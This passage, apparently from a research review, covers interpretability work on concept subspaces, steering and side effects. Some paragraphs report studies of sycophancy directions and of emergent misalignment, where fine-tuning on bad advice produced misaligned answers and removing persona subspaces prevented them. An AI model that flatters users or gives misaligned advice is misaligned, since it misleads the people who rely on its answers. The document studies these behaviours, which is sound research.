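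The same method selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, nearly all of them among these 28. The counts for months and weekdays may be smaller partly because a neuron's vector is less likely to pass the 40% threshold for a subspace of rank 8 than for one of rank 16. The scores of individual neurons also had a correlation of at least 0.70 between every pair of tasks. The principal angles, the copying experiments and the neurons are all evidence for a mechanism around layer 18.

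For hierarchies, reading and steering gave different results when Sakata and colleagues used the same concept vectors for both. To identify a child's parent, they chose the vector with the largest dot product with the child's activation. To change the model's answer from France to Germany, they subtracted the vector for France and added the one for Germany.

When the map was fitted on another domain, identification often remained fairly accurate, but steering became much less effective and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The lower overlap between domains is consistent with the steering results. Identification is an easier test because the correct vector only has to score higher than the alternatives. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the ideal steering direction may still identify the right parent, but adding it moves the activation only 30% as far in that direction as an ideal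 vector of the same length would. Most of the change is in other directions, where it may do nothing or interfere.

Yuan and Su wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and causal chains, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. Classifiers trained on one form identified the concept in another with 33% to 60% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The forms therefore share information about the concepts that a linear classifier can use.

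They also copied whole activations between forms and measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When they copied from English to mathematics, 65% to 73% of these tokens stayed the same, compared with only 16% to 22% from English to Python. They suggest this is because prose and mathematics both describe a conclusion, whereas code describes a procedure.

To find a common subspace, the paper averaged each concept over all six forms and kept ten principal components. Copying only these ten dimensions between prompts that express the same concept preserved 90% to 96% of the output, compared with 44% to 56% for the whole activation. This is weak evidence of sharing, because the output should stay the same whether the ten dimensions carry the concept or are irrelevant to it. Copying from a prompt with a different concept would be a better test, because the output should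 then change in a predictable way. The paper also reports that removing the ten dimensions disrupts the output, which suggests that the model uses them.

Averaging over the forms also leaves only one subspace to examine. We can't tell from it whether the six forms have similar spans, since PCA would return ten directions even if each form represented the concepts in its own subspace. We could compute principal angles between the forms by fitting a subspace to each one separately, but the estimates would be noisy with three examples per concept and form.

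For sycophancy, geometric overlap and causal importance differ. In *Gotta Catch them all*, adding eight directions to neutral activations reproduced on average 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, one of three kinds of sycophancy. Results for the other two kinds varied too much between situations to be reliable. Removing 32 directions at layer 22 had little effect on any of the three. The disruption in excess of that from removing random directions was at most 6.3% of the disruption from removing the layer's entire output.

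Testing the model's attention heads, which move information between token positions, also gave a different result from comparing the angles. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two kinds, and none was specific to either of the others. Yet of the three subspaces, the warm one overlapped most with another. A large overlap at one layer doesn't mean that the same components produced the activations.

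### Does overlap predict side effects?

Steering a model by adding a vector v from one behaviour's subspace may disturb another behaviour with subspace B. One guide to how much is the captured share, here the fraction of v's squared length that lies in B. The average of this share over all directions in the first subspace equals the projection overlap if the two subspaces have equal rank. For the persona and style cores, the average is 18%.

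The share for a particular steering vector can be far from this average. The persona and style cores have only one or two directions largely in common. A persona vector along one of these lies mostly in the style core, while a vector along most of the other persona directions has little in it. Before steering, it is therefore more useful to calculate how much of the actual vector lies in the style core than to rely on the overlap of the two subspaces.

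Even that share is only a geometric prediction, because later layers determine the effect on the output. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, fitted four-dimensional persona subspaces at layers 18, 24 and 30 and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

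The persona subspaces had a mean cosine of 0.565 with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so removing them might have worked by disrupting that character. This overlap did not explain the effect, because removing the subspaces still reduced misaligned answers to zero after the researcher made them orthogonal to the assistant direction.

Another side effect of the removal was that the model no longer learned the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The study can't distinguish between removing a tendency to misbehave and removing the ability to play a bad character at all. It measured both outcomes with the same alignment score, so the second result is not independent of the first.

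Side effects can also be asymmetric, which a symmetric overlap score can't predict. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised the model's preference for misaligned medical answers by 51 nats (a unit of log-probability), while fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised its preference for misaligned financial answers by only 11. The difference may depend on the training data or on how far each fine-tune moved the model, and the angle between the two domains' subspaces doesn't measure either of these.

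*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* compares behaviours only after removing decision-related variation, so two behaviours could overlap little in what remains and still affect each other through the decision. A direct test would steer each behaviour in turn, measure how much every other behaviour changes, and check whether the share of the steering vector in each other behaviour's subspace predicts that change.
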